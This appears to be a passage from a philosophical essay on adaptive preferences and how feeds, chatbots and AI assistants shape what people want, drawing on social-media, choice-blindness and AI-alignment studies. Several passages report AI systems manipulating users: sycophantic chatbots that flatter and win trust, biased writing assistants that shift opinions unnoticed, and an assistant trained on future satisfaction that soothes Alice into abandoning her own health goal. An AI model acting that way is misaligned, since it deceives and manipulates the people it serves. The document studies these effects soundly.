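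Stoljar's view gives a direct answer about Meredith, whose wish for breast surgery rests on the idea that a woman should look as her partner likes. The neutral tests did not handle that case well. But Stoljar's verdict depends on our knowing which norms are false. People often act on false ideas about honour, diet and the afterlife, and most of us would still call many of those choices their own. It may be better to say that an oppressive norm gives outsiders a reason to doubt that a preference is the person's own than that it always settles the question.

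Martha Nussbaum starts from what people need. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think they were entitled to better. Asking them beforehand whether they were satisfied might have revealed only how little they had come to expect. The economist Amartya Sen made the same point about happiness, observing that an ill-fed and ill person can still rate highly for it if she has learned to have "realistic" desires (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

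Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, things a person should be able to do or be. They include living a life of normal length, bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, and practical reason, which is the ability to form and revise one's own idea of a good life. She thinks a just society owes everyone a decent minimum of each, whether or not they ask for it. Because the list concerns what people are able to do, Nussbaum does not object when a woman with plenty of food chooses to fast, but she thinks a woman who goes hungry because there is no food lacks something, whatever she says about it.

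A list of entitlements does not tell us which preferences to question. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers a test. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if three things are true:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing.
3. We have reason to think that she would give it up if she examined it and lived under better conditions.

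Khader wants outsiders to use the test as a reason to start a conversation, which may show them that they were wrong. A woman who gives the best food to her husband may believe she deserves less, or she may have worked out that the family will starve if he is too weak to earn. Her preference is a likely candidate for an adaptive preference only if she believes she deserves less.

Khader's test does not require the person to have once wanted something better. According to LibreTexts, Khader thinks some familiar cases of adaptive preference do not fit Elster's account, in which people stop wanting what they cannot get. Someone who grew up with very little may never have wanted more in the first place. Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. Her test is therefore less about whether a preference is a person's own than about whether others may treat it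 as decisive when choosing what to do for her.

### Is adaptation an objection at all?

Most adults have given up ambitions they couldn't achieve. A woman who wanted to play football for her country may be coaching children at forty and have no wish to swap. Her preference adapted to her options, but calling it defective would be absurd. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection. In his later reply to Colburn, he adds that this reflection should cover how the preference arose as well as what the person prefers.

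The philosopher Dale Dorsey went further in 2017. He took no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but he argued that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Comparing the coach with a woman who has stopped minding hunger makes this plausible. Both adjusted to what they could get. The difference seems to be that hunger is bad for people and coaching children isn't, which we could say without mentioning adaptation.

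*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by arguing that only some adaptive preferences contain an error in reasoning, in which a person changes the meaning of the reasons that support the preference. For example, a man who always wanted "good company" might once have meant friends who argued with him, and now mean someone who never does. He can give the same reason as before and fail to notice that its meaning has changed. This would explain how a person can adapt without feeling that he has changed his mind.

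Even if adaptation isn't a defect, it can also weaken a person's report of contentment as evidence about their circumstances. Suppose a woman's situation is as likely to be good as bad, and 90% of people in good situations say that they are content. If only 20% of people in bad situations say so, then her saying it raises the chance that her situation is good to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If people adapt so well that 80% of those in bad situations also say it, the chance is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The figures are invented, but they show how adaptation can make a sincere report almost useless as evidence. Dorsey could accept this, because the woman's situation is still what would be bad for her.

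Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the judgment of people who know their own situation. People without a given illness or disability tend to rate life with it as worse than those who have it do. Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, explains the gap mainly by hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to one's state, good or bad, and judge from there. She argues that none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences shows that these patients are irrational. She considers their preferences adapted, as anyone's are after moving house or having children, and argues that health services shouldn't discount them. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, similarly argues that neither autonomy-based nor welfare-based accounts support the blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their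 own lives.

These cases explain why many people find the concept of adaptive preferences disrespectful. Telling a poor or disabled woman that her preferences are adaptive can sound like telling her that her opinion of her own life doesn't count. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to avoid this by setting requirements for the options a person has and leaving her free to prefer any of them. If a village had only two jobs, both dangerous, we could criticise a miner's options without criticising the miner for choosing the pit.

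Another reply to the charge of disrespect is that the weight of a preference depends on what we use it for. The miner's preference may be entirely reasonable, and it should decide which of the two jobs he takes, but it would be a bad argument against making the pit safer. We can say this without questioning his rationality.

### Options taken away and options added

A company that launches a feed adds an option. Ben can still read, phone a friend or go to bed, and now he can also watch clips. On the face of it, his case is the reverse of Elster's fable, because the fox has lost an option or never had it, while Ben has come to want a great deal of something he has in abundance.

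Colburn's account still applies despite this difference, since hidden influence can work on someone with excellent options. But an anonymous referee suggested to Bruckner that anyone who objects only to covert influence has left the debate about adaptive preferences. Bruckner isn't sure, because he reads Colburn as explaining what is wrong with one subset of these preferences. For feeds, the referee seems right. Objecting to what the feed conceals means objecting to how Ben's taste arose, as Christman does, and Ben's other options are irrelevant to that. An objection to his conditions has to show that adding a strong option can make the others worse.

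Feeds can remove options even for people who don't use them. Suppose eight friends play football on Thursdays and need at least six for a game. If three of them start staying in to watch clips, the other five can no longer play. One of the five might then decide that Thursday football was never much fun. He is like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and he lost the game because of other people's use of a product. A person's own feed use can also reduce his options, since friends drift away when he stops calling them.

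The alternatives might also stay just as good but start to seem dull. If people get used to intense entertainment as they do to other things, a man who has watched clips for a year may start to find films slow. The evidence for this is thin. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people got used to warm chatbots, but that leaves open whether they came to enjoy human company less.

It is also not always bad for one thing to make another seem dull. Someone who has read a lot of Jane Austen may no longer enjoy formulaic romances, but we don't usually think reading Austen has harmed her. She can say what the romances lack. Ben may also be able to say what is wrong with novels, but he may just find them slow after watching clips for an hour.

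Ben could take a version of the test for the man in the city flat by spending a month without the feed. If he began to enjoy novels again, we would know that his low opinion of them depended on the feed. That wouldn't prove the feed worse than novels, since people also enjoy plain food more after a fast. But if the clips are why everything else bores Ben, it would be circular to use his boredom to justify giving him more clips. Elster made the same objection to using the fox's opinion of the grapes to justify keeping them from him. His argument therefore applies to engineered stimuli, but only if the dulling really occurs, and only to comparisons with the things that have become dull.

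### Lives a person can imagine

An option also does little for someone who never thinks of it. If joining a choir never occurs to Ben, he will choose as though there were none, even if there is one in the next street. A product could therefore give him more things he can do while narrowing the range of lives he considers. Sneddon's idea of deep autonomy, the capacity to reassess one's whole idea of a good life, is useful here.

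In *Advertising and deep autonomy* (2001), Sneddon argued that critics of advertising had split into two camps. Some worried about whether advertisements interfere with particular choices, and others about the values that advertising spreads as an institution. He thought the split came from misunderstanding autonomy. If autonomy means ruling oneself, then the values matter because a person uses them to judge her life. *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* also argues that the usual debate relies on too shallow a notion of autonomy, but draws on Kant for a deeper one.

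Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, argues that freedom is valuable as a means and isn't a central value in itself. By that reasoning, a shop that expands from five kinds of cola to forty does almost nothing for a customer's capacity to govern herself, and a feed with a billion clips may do as little. Meeting people who live differently and having the words to compare their lives with her own would help.

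Cunningham's example of the committed Catholic is a good reason for caution. Almost any absorbing way of life narrows what a person considers. A monk or a devoted angler may go for years without thinking seriously about living differently, yet their devotion still seems to be their own. If considering few alternatives were enough to disqualify a preference, it would disqualify theirs as well as Ben's.

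A defender of Sneddon can say that the Catholic knows that other people live without her faith, and can explain why she doesn't. The question about Ben would then be whether he could take an alternative seriously if he came across one. Feeds don't necessarily prevent this. Netflix's recommendations gave Ellie House an idea about herself that she hadn't considered, while a feed that showed Farah mostly one kind of Muslim woman misled her about the kind of life she was living. The effect on a person's imagination seems to depend on what the system shows her and what else she has to compare it with. It is probably strongest for someone who started young, or who gets most of her news and company from the same source.

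### Dev and the other three

The objection to poor conditions hardly applies to Ana. Unlike the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, she still wants more sleep and says so. She is unhappy because the feed leaves her too little time for sleep and she hasn't come to value it any less.

Chloe is a character planner because she decided openly to change what she wanted. On Colburn's account, she remains one even though the app's methods were hidden. He mentions in a note that someone who fails to change herself openly might turn to a master of covert techniques, and that her decision to do so can still be open. But Stoljar would ask why Chloe wanted to exercise. If Chloe believed that a woman has to be thin to be worth anything, Stoljar would deny that her wish was autonomous, even if she asked for the app freely and is now glad she did.

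The substantive accounts, which philosophers developed for much worse situations than Ben's, mostly don't disqualify his preference. Play is on Nussbaum's list, and a man who has a job and enough friends can watch clips every night without falling below any plausible minimum. If he loses as much sleep as Ana does, his health might eventually fall below it. Otherwise, the case against his preference depends on whether the feed has made other ways of spending an evening seem dull or stopped him from thinking of them. We can't find out by asking him how he feels, because he would say he was content either way, but we might if he spent a month away from the feed.

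It isn't obvious what Dev prefers. If he had a chatbot and no friends nearby, choosing the chatbot showed only that he liked it better than silence, so it doesn't prove that he likes it better than friendship or doesn't want company. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues that the label "adaptive preference" covers several states of mind that call for different responses. Dev may prefer the chatbot, he may have given up on people, or he may believe that nobody would want to know him. Correcting that belief could be enough to change what he wants, whereas if he has given up, someone might need to be very patient with him.

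Suppose Dev says that he would choose the chatbot even if he had friends around. Khader's second condition probably holds, since isolation is bad for most people. The first is less clear. Affiliation is on Nussbaum's list, but a man can prefer talking to a machine and still have colleagues, a sister he visits and neighbours he likes. If the chatbot is all he has, the preference looks inconsistent with basic flourishing. Dev also deserves some of the trust that Mitchell would give to patients, because he knows what life with a companion chatbot is like and most of the people who pity him don't.

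The third condition is that the preference would change if his circumstances improved, and nobody can tell whether it would by looking at him now. The obvious way to find out is to give him a real chance of company. This is also much less paternalistic than taking the chatbot away, because it adds an option he can refuse. One awkward evening wouldn't settle the matter, since people who have spent a year alone are often out of practice, and he is used to a chatbot that never shows boredom. But if he had good friends within reach for a year or two and still preferred the chatbot, Khader's test would no longer give a reason to set his preference aside.

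## Whether people endorse engineered wants, and whether their endorsement is reliable

Whether Dev would still prefer his chatbot if he had friends is an empirical question, and so is much of what the endorsement and historical views depend on. Frankfurt's test depends on whether people approve of their wants, and Christman's reflection test on whether they would accept how those wants arose. Economists' experiments show how far people disown their use of social media. Psychologists have found that people will sincerely defend opinions they never held, so it isn't obvious how much we can learn from their approval of a want.

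### People who pay for a time limit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much time people spend on social media against their own earlier wishes. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people consume more than they would have chosen in advance.

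To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. So part of the demand for these apps comes from having used them, which fits the idea that a feed strengthens people's desire for what it shows them. This kind of habit formation isn't necessarily bad, since people who practise the piano also come to want to play more.

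To measure self-control problems, the economists let a random group set daily time limits on each app, without paying them to do so. A limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override it immediately. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a later policy brief on the experiment, also called *Digital addiction*, that 89% of the group set limits. According to the original paper, 78% kept binding ones until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, about 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

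People rarely pay to make something they want harder to get. Someone who does is acting like Ana when she asks a friend to take her phone at eleven, and paying is better evidence of a second-order volition than complaining about screen time.

Allcott and colleagues estimated that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%. This estimate, which made the paper well known, is larger than 22 minutes because it includes the effect of habit. Someone who watches less tonight also wants to watch slightly less tomorrow, so the effect of removing a self-control problem builds up. The estimate comes from a model that assumes, among other things, that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. The 22-minute figure doesn't depend on these assumptions because the experiment measured it directly.

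Neither number describes a typical user, because people differ so much. By the model's estimates, 22% of participants lost less than ten minutes a day to self-control problems, while 13% lost more than a hundred. Before the experiment, about 42% expressed no wish to change the time they spent on their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Many people therefore seem to be like Ana, and many also say what Ben says.

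The experiment can't show how many of the contented 42% have always thought as they do and how many have had their standards changed by their phones. It is therefore a good test of how often engineered wants fail the endorsement view, but not of whether that view is right. The face-value view also gets some support, because people can use something more than they would like and still benefit greatly from it. Allcott and colleagues put the welfare loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of the annual benefits from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

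A choice made in advance doesn't obviously have more authority than one made at the time. Ana's plan on Monday morning for Monday night is an ordinary preference formed earlier, and she may have planned too strict an evening. In forthcoming work, Allcott, Gentzkow and other colleagues are studying what happened when some participants could extend a limit only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, the wait should stop people who are merely tempted and let through those who have a good reason to go on. Someone who still wants the clips after waiting twenty minutes gives better evidence of endorsement than someone who taps "ignore" at once.

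Participants correctly predicted that the payments would make them use the apps less even after the payments ended, so they knew that use builds demand. But when they heard that a bonus was coming, they hardly cut down before it started, though someone who took habit formation into account would have. People apparently know in general terms how their taste for a feed grows but don't act on that knowledge. Christman's 1991 version of the historical view asks whether a person would have resisted if she had paid attention, and these participants plainly had some knowledge they could have paid attention to.

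The study is limited by its timing, early in the coronavirus pandemic and before short videos took over most platforms. The participants chose to join a study of phone use, though the estimated effect grows when the economists reweight the sample to resemble the country. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and a feature they had to find in a settings menu would have done less. The economists did not compare a feed with and without the designs that critics blame. The same participants said that they exercised too little and ate too much unhealthy food, so people can fall short of their own plans for reasons other than platform design. Allcott and colleagues want more research to separate addictive features, which users would choose in advance not to have, from features that are simply engaging. The question now has legal stakes, since in March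 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms.

### Leaving only if everyone leaves

Unlike Ana, who wants to stop and can't, some people could stop but don't want to be the only ones who do. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, which Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. The researchers asked the students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because they knew the researchers would later pick a sum at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it.

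The researchers then asked students to suppose that all the other participants at their university would also get an offer to deactivate. In the last step, students said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate together.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
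| Payment needed if others also get an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would rather everyone quit, judging by their payments | 60% | 46% |

A student can consistently want $55 to leave TikTok while everyone else stays on it and also be willing to pay $24 to get rid of it for everyone. If her well-being in a world without TikTok is set at 0, using it alongside everyone else is worth −$24 to her, and staying off it while everyone else uses it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79. A company that saw only her choice between using it and not using it would conclude that it was doing her $55 worth of good.

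Among users who wished their platform would go away, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out. To check that students weren't merely expressing a dislike of phones, the researchers repeated the study with map apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. This rules out a general distaste for apps, but it doesn't show how much social media's bad reputation influenced the answers.

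The result is a problem for the face-value view, though it doesn't refute it. Anyone who holds that view has to count a preference for a world without TikTok. Recommender systems don't count this preference, because nothing a single user does on TikTok reveals it. Companies' claim to be giving people what they want therefore seems weakest for the companies with the most users.

The 2023 working paper on TikTok by Bursztyn and colleagues supports the endorsement view less than one might expect. A student who joins TikTok so that she isn't left out may approve of her wish to use it, given that her friends are there, but she rejects the situation that makes the wish sensible. She isn't failing to control a craving, and the paper points out that people with perfect self-control can fall into the same trap. Her case is like the village miner's, and like that of the five friends who lost their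 Thursday football when the other three stayed in. It supports the view that conditions matter. It also bears on the objection that a feed only ever gives people another option, because staying off TikTok gets worse for nonusers when others join. In the study, 83% of nonusers would pay something for a TikTok-free month.

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60% would pay for a month without it. Among Instagram users, 57% would prefer a world without the platform, but only 46% would pay for a month without it. Perhaps TikTok users find a month off with their friends more appealing than abolishing the platform. Students also put the chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen at only about 45%, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. Students' social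 lives also probably depend on these platforms more than most people's do.

The trap doesn't require an algorithm or a product that adapts to its user either. In a survey that Bursztyn and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would have preferred a world without any of them.

### What a feed selects and what its users ask for

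Brown argued that behavioural signals are a poor guide to what users approve of. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested a similar claim on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected for each of 806 users the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

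Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the plain chronological list, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. At least for politics, then, the ranking held people's attention with material they said they would rather not see. Much of it was angry. The algorithm's political tweets were angrier than those in the chronological list by 0.75 standard deviations, a far larger difference than any in what users said they wanted.

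Milli and colleagues also used the answers to construct a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was calmer and less partisan, but almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that gave people what they asked for would spare them some anger but might also shelter them from disagreement. On the endorsement view, that is not a problem if the reader approves of wanting such a feed. Sneddon would object, because such a reader meets fewer people who might make her reconsider.

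The study measured people's considered first-order wants, but Frankfurt's question is whether people want to have the wants they do. Someone can say he wants more videos of quarrels in car parks and still wish he didn't enjoy them. A feed could therefore match users' answers perfectly while they disapproved of their own taste. Systems trained on user ratings have the same limitation. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each rated only about twenty tweets. Over time the algorithm also influences whom people follow, so it affected even the chronological list.

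The evidence on companion chatbots is thinner. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made people want more AI companionship, but people can want something more without disowning the want. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes experiments with sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them. People trusted the sycophantic answers more, were more likely to return, and often called the chatbots "objective" or "fair" when they had only echoed the user's own opinions. If Dev's chatbot is like this, he may sincerely endorse his preference because he thinks the chatbot is an honest friend, and be wrong about its honesty. His mistake would resemble Farah's, and Frankfurt's test would miss it for the same reason. Giving companion-app users a version of the time limits would be an inexpensive way to learn whether they are more like Ana or Ben.

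### Defending answers they never gave

The evidence so far relies on what people say they want, or on the price they put on it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Thomas Strandberg of Lund University in Sweden have shown how easily people accept choices they didn't make as their own. In earlier studies of looks, tastes and smells, the researchers gave participants something other than what they had chosen. Many participants didn't notice, and went on to explain why they had chosen it. The researchers call this choice blindness.

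Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the trick to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When a participant folded the first page over, a slip of paper stuck to the glue and came off, exposing a version in which two statements were reversed. The researcher then asked the participant to read some answers aloud and explain them.

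Participants noticed a bit under half the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed about a third when their original rating was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely to notice.

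In the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election, the same group tried it on voting. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked 162 people how they meant to vote and had them rate twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 of them, the researcher secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. When the researcher asked these people to justify the altered answers, they corrected only 22% of them. The researcher then added up the scores, and 92% of these participants accepted a total that put them on the opposite side from where they had started. Asked again how they would vote, they moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false score on a 100-millimetre line, compared with less than 2 in the control group. One in ten of those given altered forms switched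 from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other.

The 92% acceptance rate is less surprising than it sounds. As Hall and colleagues note, participants could see their answers being added up, so anyone who had missed the alterations had little choice but to accept the total. The better-known 48% said to be open to changing sides includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Still, neither point easily explains the change in voting intentions.

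These results weaken the endorsement view because they show that people can produce sincere, well-argued endorsements on demand. Frankfurt compared wholehearted commitment to checking a sum and getting the same total again. The Swedish experiments are like a case where someone has altered the figures, and people add them carefully and accept the total.

*Depolarizing American voters*, which used the same method with supporters of both American parties, suggests that people probably look at their own survey answers and infer the reasons behind them. Someone who sees that she ticked a box concludes that she must have had a reason to tick it. Ben has watched clips for two hours a night for a year, and he may have similarly inferred that he thinks them worth watching, since people who value their time don't usually waste it. Nobody falsified his record the way the Lund researchers falsified their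 participants' answers, but a ranking formula had a large part in producing it, and he reads it as evidence of his own taste.

How far this goes is uncertain. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). People also felt less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. So something of the original opinion survives, and it may be useful to ask people how sure they are as well as what they approve of. In the Swedish election study, about half of those whose vote the trick didn't influence said they had a settled political identity or had always voted a certain way. A long-held commitment is harder to change with this method than an opinion about petrol tax. This fits Killmister's thought that a person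 can test a questionable value against her other values, provided that enough of them are intact.

The historical view has a further problem because it concerns the past, and the trick damages memory. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which people who had missed a reversal later tried to recall their original answers. Their recollection had moved in the direction of the reversal for 68% of those statements, while their recollection of untouched statements differed from the original in 19% of cases. Christman can reply that his test gives the person a true history and so doesn't rely on her memory. This defends the 2009 version fairly well, but the 1991 version also depends on whether she would have objected at the time, and her account of that would be unreliable after such an experiment.

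### Opinions that come with the autocomplete

Choice blindness depends on a conjuror's trick that few products use, but writing assistants change opinions through ordinary use. In 2023, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant set up to favour one side. It influenced both the views in their posts, according to 500 independent judges, and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

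The GPT-3 result has held up, though the model is now very old. Naaman's group published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to the abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people took part, and the attitudes of those who used the biased assistant moved towards its position. Participants wrote essays on subjects such as standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote. A Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

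The researchers also warned some people about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American.

An opinion on the death penalty isn't a want, but a person judges her wants by her opinions about what is worth doing, and on the most plausible version of the endorsement view, those opinions give her approval its authority. If writing one essay with a biased assistant can change a person's opinion without her noticing, it becomes more believable that a year of using a feed changed Ben's idea of a well-spent evening. This is still a guess, because the studies measured opinions after a single task, and writing an essay required participants to make arguments, which watching a feed of clips doesn't.

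The failure of warnings could mean two different things for the historical view. Perhaps the participants learned where their opinion came from and were content to keep it. The opinion would then be theirs on Christman's test, just as a voter can learn that a persuasive article was party propaganda and still think its argument good. Or the warning may have come too late, because the influence had already changed how participants saw the issue by the time they judged it. The data fit both readings. Colburn's test, oddly, gives the clearest answer. An influence that still works on people who know about it isn't covert, so he would need a different objection to it.

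A warning that the assistant is biased is also much vaguer than the history Christman has in mind. A woman who reads it doesn't learn that she has moved half a point towards letting felons vote, or that she would probably not have moved without the assistant. One reason to tell Ben how he came to his opinion was to let him judge it for himself. These experiments suggest that a general notice, such as a line in the app's terms of service saying that the feed may influence his preferences, would do little to help him.

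### Judging somebody else's true self

Philosophers and designers also judge which of other people's desires are really their own, and this judgement has its own bias. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad, and that observers with different values disagree about where the true self lies. When a man was attracted to men but believed this was wrong, liberals more often assigned the attraction to his true self, and conservatives more often assigned the belief.

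Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses Pierpont, a man in this position whose church had taught him to disapprove of his own desires. Members of the public tend to say that his urges show who he is, while most philosophers have said that a person's values and endorsements do. So the endorsement view isn't simply common sense, though it may seem so to its defenders in Ana's case.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), another paper from the same year, argues that such beliefs also influence whether we think somebody is happy or has shown weakness of will. This might affect how people talk about phones. They may say that a woman who stays up until two watching clips has no self-control, but call her absorbed if she is reading *Emma*. The time-limit experiment is fairly safe from this worry, since its participants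 judged themselves and backed their judgement with money and twelve weeks of behaviour. Surveys in which people merely agree that they use their phones too much are less safe from it.

The historical view relies heavily on stories, which may be persuasive partly because of the same bias. Sally was kind until brainwashers made her a killer, and nearly everyone thinks the killer isn't really her. If they had instead made Chuck kind overnight, many people would be tempted to say that the real Chuck had finally come out, although nobody consulted him either. The story of Ann and Beth is a better argument because doing philosophy twelve hours a day is neither wicked nor saintly, though readers who think Beth's earlier life was more sensible may side with it too quickly. The bias doesn't show that history is irrelevant, because the point that the dean ignored Beth's earlier refusal holds whichever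 of her lives we prefer.

The research seems most damaging to accounts that let outsiders judge which norms are oppressive, as Stoljar's does, or that ask whether a way of life is consistent with flourishing. An outsider applying these accounts will too often find that a person's true preferences match the outsider's own. Khader's rule that a suspect preference should only start a conversation therefore looks wiser. The face-value view also holds up rather well. Hayek worried that somebody would have to decide which wants to discount, and experiments now support the idea that whoever decides will do it partly by taste.

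The bias matters less when people judge themselves. If Ana counts the desires she thinks are good as really hers, she is applying Watson's version of the endorsement view.

### Telling people where a want came from

None of these experiments deliberately produced a want, told people exactly how it was done, and then checked whether they kept it. An experiment that did all three would come closer than anything so far to applying Christman's test to real people.

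Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to one of two feeds for three months. The first feed would use its ranking to build up a taste for some kind of clip, and the second would offer the same clips without pushing them. The researchers would then tell half of each group that the feed had cultivated the taste, and how, and tell the other half nothing. This story would be false for people who had used the second feed. A month later, the researchers would count the people who still wanted the clips, judging by whether they chose the clips over good alternatives and turned down a time limit offered for free. The numbers below are invented.

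| Still want the clips a month later | Told nothing | Told that the feed cultivated the taste |
|---|---|---|
| The feed did cultivate it | 80% | 50% |
| The feed did not | 80% | 70% |

If endorsement of a taste fell by 30 points among people told a true story about how they acquired it, and by 10 points among people told a false one, the 10 points would be the effect of hearing something embarrassing about one's taste. The other 20 would suggest that people can recognise a true account of their own history and that some of them reject what it shows. If the false story also lowered endorsement by 30 points, people would be rejecting their tastes because of what a researcher had said, and their rejection would be no more reliable than their earlier approval. Choice blindness makes this a serious possibility. To have a chance of recognising a true story, people would need something they could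 check, such as a month-by-month record of what they watched and what the ranking was designed to increase.

Two additions would help with the doubts about warnings. Some participants could spend a month away from the feed before hearing the story, so that they wouldn't be judging the feed's influence while still under it. The researchers could also ask everyone at the start whether they would accept a feed that doubled their appetite for clips in three months. Christman's 1991 version gives weight to that first answer and his 2009 version to the last one, and we don't know how often the two answers would differ. If someone said no at the start but was content three months later, the two versions would give different verdicts about a real person, as they do about Beth.

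The study's ethical difficulty is nearly the same as the philosophical one. Honest researchers would have to tell volunteers that a feed might change what they want, and people who sign up on those terms are more like Chloe, who asked for a change, than like Ben. Platforms don't face this problem in the same way, since they already test feed changes on groups of users and record the results. Allcott and colleagues want platforms to give independent researchers access to such data. Researchers could then pick a past change that raised viewing, tell a random half of the affected users what the change was for and what it did to them, and see how many reset their feeds.

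## Which of a person's changing preferences a system should be built to satisfy

Suppose Ben learned how his feed had cultivated his taste for clips, and he kept the taste. Engineers would still have to decide whether to build the feed for the preferences he had before he used it, the ones he has now, or the ones he will have in a year. A similar problem arises without software. *choosing for changing selves i*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, asks which values someone should consult in deciding whether to have a child, if becoming a parent is likely to change her values. Engineers have the further problem that the system itself affects which preferences a person ends up with.

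Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant was trained with rewards for Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. In that case, she ends up eating badly without guilt and is glad of it, though the prospect would have horrified her when she made the first request.

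### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations that can arise, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads to each situation, and a *reward function* that scores every step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues extend this framework by letting the person be in different "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. The system's actions can move the person between these states. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

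When a person's preferences change, different versions of that person can score the same action differently. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that could come about.

Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. At each step, a system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. Showing him the theories scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10 by his original standards, but by a conspiracy theorist's standards the scores are 100 and −100. The original Bob would therefore want the system never to show him the theories, even if he had come to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he had stopped believing them.

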